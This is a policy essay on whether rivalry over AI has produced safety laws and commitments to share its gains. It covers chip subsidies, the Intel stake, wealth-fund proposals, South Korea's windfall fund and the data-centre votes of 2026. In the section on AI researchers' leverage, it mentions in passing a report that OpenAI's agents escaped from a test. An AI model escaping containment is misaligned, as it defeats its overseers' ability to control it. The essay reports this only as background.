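### Domestic institutions against outside pressure

| Power | Main duty on developers of advanced models | Highest penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Assess services for the public, chiefly for banned content | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| European Union | Assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
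| South Korea | Identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life | 30 million won, once the grace period ends |
| Japan | Cooperate with government policy | None |
| Britain | None specific to AI | None |

A country's place in the AI race does not predict very well how strict its safety law is. The United States and China are closest to the front and under the most competitive pressure, and neither has a national law on catastrophic risk. The EU, which the Associated Press places a distant third, has the strictest law. Japan and Britain are also well behind the leaders, but they have bound their developers less than the EU has.

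A power's institutions are a better guide to whether it binds itself than the competitive pressure it faces. The agency that already controlled what people in China read online wrote the country's AI rules. The EU had decades of experience with product safety law and a parliament that could refuse to give way to the largest member states. In Britain, a government with a large majority could shelve its own bill without anyone else's agreement. The EU also gives up less by regulating than it appears to, because Europe has few frontier developers to lose, and the governments that did have promising ones tried hardest to weaken the rules.

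Outside pressure most clearly affected rules that governments had already drafted or passed. It probably helped soften China's draft and delay the EU's rules, and it may have contributed to Britain's lack of a bill. It did not clearly lead a government to add a safety duty in any of these cases. But five cases are very few, and they are not independent tests because the governments watched one another.

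Institutions also affected how easily a government could loosen its rules. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement by signing an order. Chinese regulators relaxed their approval process within months, largely by changing how they applied it. The EU needed a proposal from the Commission and votes in two legislative bodies, which took about seven months. It only postponed the high-risk duties. Those duties will apply on the new dates unless the same institutions agree to another delay.

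## Has AI rivalry produced binding commitments to share the gains?

In August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which pays companies to make computer chips in the United States, and warned that China was trying to get ahead in chipmaking. Congress was also responding to a chip shortage that had been interrupting work at American car factories since early 2021. The Act provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion in incentives for the industry, according to *CHIPS Program Office Launches Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the programme.

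Of the American laws that rivalry with China helped produce, this one came closest to a commitment to share the gains. It gave money to companies, which had to promise something to workers and taxpayers in return.

### The terms of the chip grants

NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program* sets out the terms for factory grants. A company that asked for more than $150 million had to plan how its factory and construction workers would get child care. A company that received more than $150 million also had to share profits with the government, up to 75 per cent of its grant, but only if a factory earned much more than the company had forecast. The Commerce Department planned to spend any proceeds on the chip industry, so ordinary taxpayers would not have received the money.

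Congress had put other terms in the Act. Contractors had to pay construction workers at least the prevailing local wage, and companies could not spend grant money on dividends or on buying back their own shares. They could still buy back shares with other money, so the department also considered whether applicants would promise not to do so for five years. GM's page *CHIPS ACT* credits a group of Democratic senators with the buyback language.

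The department's argument for these terms resembled the wartime bargain with labour. The department said that a strong workforce strategy was "critical to the economic and national security goals" of the Act, and that more people could take jobs in the industry if they had child care. But Democrats had wanted to pay for child care anyway. In November 2021 the House passed a large national programme as part of Biden's Build Back Better bill, which then died in the Senate. The chip grants let the administration get a much smaller version without another vote.

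Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, complained that the department was exceeding its authority and trying to "impose their labor agenda on this critical industry". Jack Reed, a Democratic senator, praised the profit sharing because companies would pay only if they did exceedingly well, according to *US to require companies winning chipmaking subsidies to share excess profits*. As with the *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, the rivalry seems to have helped politicians get part of what they already wanted.

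### What Intel no longer owes

In August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that Tan had agreed to give the government about 10 per cent of the company (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). The government paid $8.9 billion for the shares with money it had already promised Intel. About $5.7 billion came from the factory grants, and the rest from a programme to make secure chips for the armed forces.

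On 27 August the department and Intel rewrote the grant agreement. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, describes the changes.

| Term | Where it came from | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prevailing wages for construction workers | The Act | Stays as far as the law requires |
| No grant money for dividends or buybacks | The Act | Stays |
| Limits on expanding chipmaking in China and some other countries | The Act | Stay |
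| Child care plan and other workforce policies | Mostly the department | Removed, except where the law requires them |
| Share of unexpectedly high profits | The department | Removed |
| Construction milestones before each payment | The department | Removed |

Most of the terms that survived were in the statute, because the department could drop only the conditions it had written itself. Intel's workers were not a party to the agreement, so the department and Intel did not need their consent. The rule aimed at China also survived. Deseret News describes it as a ten-year ban on new chip investments in "countries of concern", and Intel might have to repay its grants if it broke the ban.

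The shares could still bring the public far more money than the old terms would have. Intel's factory award was worth up to about $7.9 billion, so the most it could have owed under profit sharing was about $5.9 billion. In November 2026, Trump estimated the government's gain on Intel at $60 billion to $70 billion, Sen reports in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the government did better with the shares. Intel's other shareholders bore the cost, because the new shares reduced their percentage of the company.

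But no law requires the government to use its gain in any particular way. It can sell the shares whenever it likes and spend the money on anything Congress approves. It also has little control over Intel. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says U.S. govt will take a 10 percent ownership stake*, the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

Rivalry with China made Intel important to Washington, but it does not fully explain why the government wanted shares. Fortune (2025) reports that the administration regarded the CHIPS Act as a needless giveaway and hoped to profit from the money. A government could want a return on a subsidy even without a foreign rival. If the principle was that subsidised chipmakers should share their success, the administration applied it unevenly. Tom's Hardware cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House would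 not ask for shares in TSMC and Micron, which also had large grants.

The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, has counted federal stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term. Cato's Tad DeHaven told CBS News that the administration had assembled them without legislation. Some are in mining and steel, but in 2026 the government also agreed to take about 2 per cent of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025) warns applicants for chip research money that the Commerce Department may expect shares in return. The government chooses to make these contracts, one company at a time. In July 2025, Congress raised the tax credit for building chip factories from 25 to 35 per cent without requiring recipients to share profits.

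### A cut of chip sales to China

The US government gets a share of chip sales to China only if it relaxes a security rule. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold there, and in December Trump announced a 25 per cent share for the more powerful H200. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that a licensing rule of January 2026 required sellers to give the government part of their proceeds, and puts the share at 15 to 20 per cent. Trump said he had told Jensen Huang that Nvidia could not sell certain chips "unless he gave the United States of America a cut".

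Nvidia pays, or its Chinese customers do if it can raise its prices, and the Treasury receives the money. The government can enforce this easily, because a company that doesn't pay won't get a licence. The arrangement may not be legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law bars the government from charging for considering a licence application. In January 2026 Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to other countries, perhaps to avoid these restrictions.

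The share has probably raised very little money from the H200, since Nvidia says it has halted shipments to China. The arrangement also gives the Treasury a reason to favour sales that the chip controls exist to prevent. If Washington took the rivalry more seriously and banned the sales, there would be no revenue to share.

### Two Californian measures

SB 53, California's AI safety law, also orders a group of experts to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute and report by 1 January 2027. The cluster is meant to give researchers and others access to computing power, AI's most expensive input, for work that benefits the public. The law requires only the plan, and even that requirement takes effect only when the legislature provides money. California's taxpayers would pay for the cluster, not the AI companies. Senator Scott Wiener had included the same idea in SB 1047, and his argument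 was more about access for people outside the large companies than about China.

California's limit on dismissals by AI has more force against employers. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed Senator Jerry McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss someone, because he thought its requirements were too broad. In 2026 the state adopted a limit on firing decisions made by AI alone. Employers have to pay for a person to make the decision, and workers get some protection from a machine's mistakes, but not from a manager who decides to replace them with AI. The rule governs how companies treat employees, and the rivalry between AI powers does not seem to have led to it.

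### Funds, dividends and taxes that nobody has enacted

American politicians and AI companies have proposed sharing much larger sums, but by early December 2026 none of the main proposals had become law.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders's wealth fund | AI companies with yearly revenue of at least $200 million, in a single tax of half their shares | Every American, as a yearly dividend of more than $1,000 |
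| Sam Altman's 5 per cent stake | OpenAI, and any other leading AI companies that agreed to join | The public, through a fund run by the government |
| Dario Amodei's "token tax" | AI companies, at perhaps 3 per cent of their revenue from the use of models | The government, to redistribute |
| Senator Mark Warner's National Workforce Transition Fund | AI data centres, through revenue linked to the depreciation of their equipment | Workers who need retraining, and employers that keep staff |

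Sanders introduced his bill in June. In The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, he justifies it by arguing that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and the work of tens of millions of people. That argument does not depend on competition with China. He expects the bill's fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay out 5 per cent a year, or $350 billion. The bill would be binding if it passed. McNeal (2026) explains in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* that an independent commission could use the fund's votes to block company decisions that harmed the public. The government gave up most of that power in the Intel deal.

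Altman's proposal is much smaller. At Sanders's valuation, 5 per cent of the same companies would be worth $700 billion, and the same rate of payment would give each American about $100 a year. The stake would also begin as a gift, so OpenAI could settle the terms before it gave anything. Altman proposed something similar in 2021, a yearly tax on large companies, payable in shares, to give every American adult a part of AI's gains. That was before ChatGPT and the chip controls, so he can't have got the idea from the more recent rivalry.

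His company may have other reasons for wanting it now. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owned part of a company would be reluctant to let it fail, and might also hesitate to suspend its most profitable model. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict without owning any shares. A public that received a dividend would have some of the same interest in the company's success. A commitment to share AI's gains could therefore make safety rules harder to enforce.

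Trump has supported the idea without proposing a law. In June 2026 he said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a possible fund to which OpenAI would donate shares and reports that Anthropic was not taking part. In October he raised the possibility of Intel-style deals with both companies but ruled out nationalising them. In November he considered a stake in Nvidia and said it was "probably not too late", but CBS News reports that he worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

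Supporters of a wealth fund often cite Norway and Alaska, which invest their oil money for the public. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind those funds. Norway's government, for example, had rights to the oil before anyone pumped it, whereas Sanders would have to take half of each company from its present owners, who would certainly go to court. The shares could also collapse in value if competitors caught up, so a promise of $1,000 a year depends partly on American companies staying ahead. A dividend might therefore give the public a new reason to support the race.

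### Jobs in China

China's leaders have promised to protect workers from AI, but mostly in plans that workers cannot enforce. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan to spread the technology through the economy. Its targets are for use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan also directs officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards work that creates jobs, but it sets no penalty for companies that replace their staff with AI.

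The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan made similar promises, calling for a response to AI's effect on employment and a larger share of national income for workers. The legislature approved the final plan in March 2026. Such plans influence officials, whose superiors judge them partly on whether they meet the targets, but workers cannot sue if their wages do not rise. The rivalry helps explain why China wants AI everywhere so quickly. The promises about jobs fit better with the government's long-standing fear of unemployment and unrest, although rapid adoption makes that problem more urgent.

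Chinese workers have stronger protection under an older law. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data until his employer switched to AI and dismissed him. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful. An employer can end a contract after a major change in circumstances, but this company had chosen to adopt AI, so the change did not count. In 2026 a Hangzhou court ruled similarly for a quality inspector whose employer dismissed him after he refused another job that would have cut his pay from 25,000 yuan a month to 15,000.

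In these cases, the employer pays the dismissed worker. Under the Labour Contract Law, an unlawfully dismissed worker can ask for the job back or for double the normal severance, usually two months' pay for each year of service. But the rulings do not ban automation. The same law allows mass layoffs after a major technological innovation if the employer first tries to change the contracts, consults the workers and reports its plan to the authorities. Chinese courts are also not strictly bound by each other's decisions, though officials publicise cases like these as guidance.

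The Labour Contract Law, the most enforceable of these Chinese protections, took effect in 2008, long before the AI rivalry. It shows that a country may have a distributional commitment before anyone makes a promise about AI. Most American workers have no equivalent, because their employers can dismiss them without giving a reason.

### South Korea's windfall

South Korea has gone furthest in legislating on the income from AI because that income suddenly became large. Samsung and SK hynix make the memory chips that AI data centres need. The Dong-Ilbo's *Presidential office floats nationwide AI dividend* (2026) cites estimates that the two companies could pay more than 100 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027. The country's total corporate tax revenue in 2025 was 84.6 trillion won.

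In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, proposed returning part of the extra revenue to the public as a "national dividend". He argued that the whole country had built the industry over half a century, so its people deserved some of the returns. He also thought AI's profits would naturally concentrate in a few hands, and described sharing them as "a cost for maintaining the system", according to The Korea Herald's *Lee aide suggests sharing AI boom tax windfalls through ‘citizen dividend’*. This comes close to Hobsbawm's idea that elites share wealth to protect capitalism, but Kim was worried about inequality inside South Korea and did not cite a rival system that might attract people who lost out.

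Investors feared a new tax on profits. The South Korean stock market lost more than $300 billion within hours, then recovered some of it, according to El Financiero's *¿Corea del Sur creará su ‘Pensión del Bienestar?* (2026). Kim said that he meant to use existing taxes, and the president's office called the proposal his personal opinion. The opposition People Power Party called it socialism.

The government chose to save and invest the money instead. In July it announced a fund for AI and chip projects that would also reduce inequality and help young people with housing and jobs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to use AI tax windfall to fund public projects*. By August the plan also covered education, regional economies and seven industries of the future, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026). The National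 Assembly passed the Future Fund Act on 2 December by 158 votes to 95, with nine abstentions, according to a summary of a Yonhap news agency report. The fund's main income is domestic tax revenue above its ten-year trend.

According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Budget reaches 825 trillion won after bipartisan deal*, the government had 162.3 trillion won (about $122 billion) to divide and first planned to spend 45.4 trillion on projects, use 12.5 trillion to reduce borrowing, and keep the remaining 104.4 trillion in reserve. The opposition wanted to use the whole sum to repay debt, and got the amount for reducing borrowing raised to 17.5 trillion. The next day, The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026) reported that the Future Fund would probably start with at least 200 trillion won.

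The Act constrains the government. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) reports that ministers had wanted the power to change up to 30 per cent of the fund's planned spending without parliament's approval, and that the final deal reduced this to 20 per cent. But the Act gives no citizen a right to a payment, and it does not make Samsung or SK hynix pay more than before. It commits the government to set money aside but leaves the choice of who benefits to later budgets.

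Two days before the vote, Kim Min-seok, the leader of the ruling Democratic Party, had proposed the dividend again, calling it a "K-bonus". He cited central bank estimates that the boom would create 576 trillion won of extra value in 2026, with 328 trillion going to businesses and 41 trillion, about 7 per cent, to households, according to The Korea Times' *DPK leader floats distributing 'public dividends' using excess tax revenue* (2026). Real household incomes had fallen 2.1 per cent in a year.

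Some analysts thought the government could use its 20 per cent discretion to pay everyone about 150,000 won, or $114. But Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute told Kim (2026), in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*, that the discretion covers only existing programmes, so a dividend would need a supplementary budget and another vote in parliament. The opposition calls the bonus an attempt to buy votes.

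Competition influences what South Korea's fund buys. Finance.ua reports that the country plans to triple public spending on AI as it tries to reach the top three. The race between the United States and China also adds money to the fund, because their companies and others are buying so many data centre chips. But the argument for giving money to households is based on falling incomes and weak spending, which would worry a South Korean government in any boom that enriched only a few companies.

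### Sharing the gains to keep public support

Trump has used a more political argument for public stakes. According to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026), he thinks Americans will like AI better if they can benefit from its success. If people who dislike AI can slow it down, a government that wants to win the race has to offer them something. The argument resembles the case for taxing the rich in wartime, except that the public would put up with higher electricity bills and less secure jobs rather than a draft.

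No government has clearly legislated to share the gains because it needed the public's approval. The South Korean fund comes nearest, but its sponsors mostly talk about growth and inequality. The American chip grants offered child care because factories needed workers, not to win approval. So far Washington has sought that approval mainly with a promise rather than a law.

In March 2026 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to supply or pay for the electricity their new data centres need, and to pay for connecting them to the grid, so that households would not have to. Trump wanted data centres built quickly to stay ahead of China, and rising bills were turning voters against them. The pledge therefore fits the argument about public support quite well. But it sets no penalty for breaking it,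 and households whose bills rise can't use it to make a claim against the companies.

Some states had already gone further. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator ordered new large data centres in the area of one power company, AEP Ohio, to pay for up to twelve years for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they say they need, even if they use less. This puts the risk of overestimating demand on the data centres' owners and makes other customers less likely to pay for unused power lines. The order is a modest but enforceable distributional commitment, and the regulator made it to deal with a local cost problem.

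Congress may follow with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and others introduced in September 2026. The bill would direct the federal energy regulator to protect electricity customers from data centres' costs. In the election on 3 November, voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres. Six days later, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the bill, according to Crowell & Moring, but it still had to consider amendments and hold a final vote. The bill would also change the federal permit process, which developers have long wanted to speed up. Congress may protect the public as part of a deal that helps the industry build, as it did with the nuclear insurance law of 1957.

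## Do workers, soldiers and voters still have the leverage they had?

About 1.3 million Americans, roughly 0.4 per cent of the population, are on active military duty. In the mass wars that brought heavy taxes on the rich, more than 2 per cent of a country's people were in uniform, which would be almost seven million Americans today. China has more soldiers than the United States but also four times as many people. Competition over AI has not led either government to start a mass draft, so nobody can argue, as Canadians did in 1917, that the rich should pay because the poor have to fight.

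A war could change this, since Russia and Ukraine have each needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers despite relying heavily on drones. But a government that expects such a war also has a strong reason to buy machines that let it fight with fewer people.

The rivalry hasn't made governments need many more workers or taxpayers either. The companies that build the most advanced models employ thousands of people, whereas the munitions factories of the world wars employed millions. Governments still depend on ordinary workers, as they did before the AI race. In 2024, individual income and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue.

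### A state that could do without people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could end governments' dependence on their people. In this account, governments serve people's interests partly because voters can remove them, and perhaps even more because governments need people's taxes, work and cooperation to run a country. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from AI profits, and a government would lose little by neglecting schools.

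Governments also depend on people to use force. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow a government that has mistreated their own communities. Even totalitarian rulers have needed people to staff their security services. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken this check and could help a government stop a protest before it grew.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that rivalry makes the problem worse, because a country that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind one that hands more of this work to machines. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, adds that a government might fall behind if it taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income. If these arguments are right, rivalry now gives governments a reason to reduce their need for people, which it increased during the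 world wars.

In the past, new weapons changed who had leverage. Drago and Laine take an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes and colleagues, 2024). Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and economic inequality fell once infantry armies had replaced the elite. The most advanced AI is scarce, like bronze, but anyone can download a fairly capable open model, which is more like iron.

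### How far are AI powers like oil states?

Drago and Laine base much of their argument on countries that depend on oil revenue. A government with enough oil money doesn't need to tax its people, so it gains little from making them productive. They cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to only 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

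Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by what each ruler feared. Rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend on welfare even when they don't need their subjects' taxes. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, he was fighting Marxist rebels backed by neighbouring South Yemen. So a foreign enemy could still help bring about concessions in a state funded by oil. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can later take such benefits back, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones may make revolt almost impossible.

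Democracy seems to offer better protection. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, for example, had honest officials and decades of stable democracy before it found oil. On this evidence, income from AI would be less dangerous in the United States and Europe than in China, where citizens cannot vote the government out.

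The comparison has other limits, and some make AI look worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and it can't replace a ruler's guards. But an oil state sells mostly to foreigners, while AI companies sell largely to businesses whose customers are ordinary people at home. If those people lost their incomes, the AI companies would lose sales too. Drago and Laine think companies and governments could eventually trade mainly with one another, but this is much more speculative than the rest of their argument.

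No AI power depends on AI revenue yet. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. All corporate taxes together, not just those on AI companies, provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. South Korea has moved furthest towards depending on AI revenue because of its tax windfall from two chipmakers. Its parties are arguing publicly over how to use the money, which looks much more like politics in Norway than in Equatorial Guinea.

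A vote also doesn't depend on the voter being useful. Retired people do little paid work and don't fight in wars, but politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may survive, but they think a government that doesn't need its citizens would find it easier to ignore them or reduce their rights. The reply is weak here because it assumes that nobody can take the vote away, which was also a problem for Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

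*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose power, points out that these scenarios assume technological progress will continue without interruption. American voters tried to interrupt that progress in November 2026.

### Data centres and the midterm elections

In the congressional elections of 3 November, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to an NBC exit poll cited in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports more than half. Both figures probably come from one survey, because the polling company SSRS ran the exit polls for a group of media organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes*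 (2026). Nearly nine in ten voters in the same polling named the cost of living as a factor. The poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so its results don't separate voters worried about unsafe models from those worried about electricity bills.

The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports its own August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their community, as did 52 per cent of Republicans. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Another 13 per cent distrusted AI or the industry. The article does not list competition with China among the reasons.

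Opponents of data centres preferred Democratic candidates for the House by 48 per cent to 25, and the link remained after adjusting for party and ideology. But it is hard to say how many votes the issue changed. CBS News found that most Republicans also did not want a data centre near them but still voted mainly for Republicans.

Elections give politicians a reason to promise voters protection, but sometimes also a reason to stop the other party from providing it. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and his opponent Jon Husted both promised to protect households from the cost of data centres' electricity. Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" and won by about five points. Husted had supported a bill to do this, which the House passed by 417 votes to 3. According to *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (Clark, 2026), Senate Democrats blocked the bill, and many people thought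 they did so to hurt Husted's campaign.

Voters were less united about taxing the rich. On the same day, Washington state voters kept a tax on household income above $1 million, while North Carolina voters halved their state's maximum income tax rate from 7 to 3.5 per cent (Byrne, 2026, *How statewide ballot measure results compare with candidate results*). These votes were not about AI, but they suggest that people who are angry about data centres will not necessarily support sharing AI's profits.

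### What a town can refuse

Voters in ten states also decided around 40 local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41, and in 40 of them voters favoured limits. The clear exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters declined to require extra hearings for large industrial projects. Engadget gave a count of 45 on election night, when five places had not yet reported, and Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 approved restrictions. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) gives a figure of at least 50, but for the whole year. The counts may differ because only some include advisory votes, or votes to remove officials who had supported data centres.

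Many of the measures are limited. Several apply only to data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, and one pause in Maine lasts 180 days. Others are strongly binding. One measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). More than half of the measures began with citizens rather than officials, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), which also cites a campaign group's estimate that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

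These votes work against the AI race and put direct pressure on a government that wants to win it. President Trump wants the United States to be the world's "AI capital" and said that communities which refuse data centres would become "backwards and poor". But the rivalry also adds to the towns' leverage, because a government in a hurry needs land and electricity that local people can withhold. This resembles the old bargain over soldiers more closely than anything else in the AI rivalry does. In return, people usually want lower bills, less noise or no data centre at all, none of which makes a model safer.

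A town's leverage is also easy to lose. A company that meets resistance can look for another site, and state law often protects a project that already has approval. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that local governments had enacted more than 300 bans, yet only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, had been delayed, compared with 38 gigawatts due by 2027. National Law Review adds that limits on new building may let the owners of existing data centres charge higher rents. A town that wants a share of the gains therefore has to get an enforceable agreement before it gives permission, because the company needs much less from the town afterwards.

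Statewide rules would be harder to avoid. Maine's legislature passed a temporary halt on permits for large data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In Ohio, campaigners are collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment to ban large data centres, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

### The people who build the models

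AI companies cannot easily replace their best researchers, so these researchers might have leverage like that munitions workers once had. In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. The number of signatories soon grew to 1,324, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI.

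The letter was closer to an industry asking for help than to a strike. The signatories did not threaten to stop work, and some of them were company leaders. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. It did help to inspire a bill in Congress.

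The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to.

Competition also weakens individual refusals. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to provide its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own companies to resist similar pressure, but both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). AI researchers may also lose their leverage sooner than most workers, because their companies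 say they are close to automating AI research.

### Does either system attract the other's citizens?

Communist parties in Western Europe once won votes by pointing to the Soviet example, but no large Western party today promises to copy China. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about three-quarters of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of China.

The United States has lost most of its lead over China in public opinion across ten high-income countries that Pew surveys regularly. In 2024, a median of 51 per cent had a favourable view of the United States and 23 per cent had one of China. In 2025 the figures were 35 and 32 per cent. The gap narrowed mostly because people thought worse of the United States, and someone can like China more than before without wanting to live under its government.

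Chinese people are much more positive about AI than Americans. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of respondents in China said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The true gap may be smaller, because Ipsos's online sample in China was more urban and educated than the population as a whole. American politicians could treat the gap as a reason to make AI more acceptable at home, but Americans who dislike AI have no obvious reason to envy a country that is spreading it as fast as possible.

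America still attracts some Chinese people. In the 2023 fiscal year, US border officers stopped about 24,000 Chinese citizens who had crossed from Mexico, roughly twelve times as many as a year earlier. Far more people fled East Germany before the Berlin Wall was built, and the Chinese migration had little to do with AI. Beijing has more reason to worry about losing researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

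People in third countries seem to want AI regulation that neither rival offers. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU, which raises its score, and many people may have been rating how much they like each power. But the result gives Washington and Beijing little reason to think that fewer rules would make them more popular abroad.
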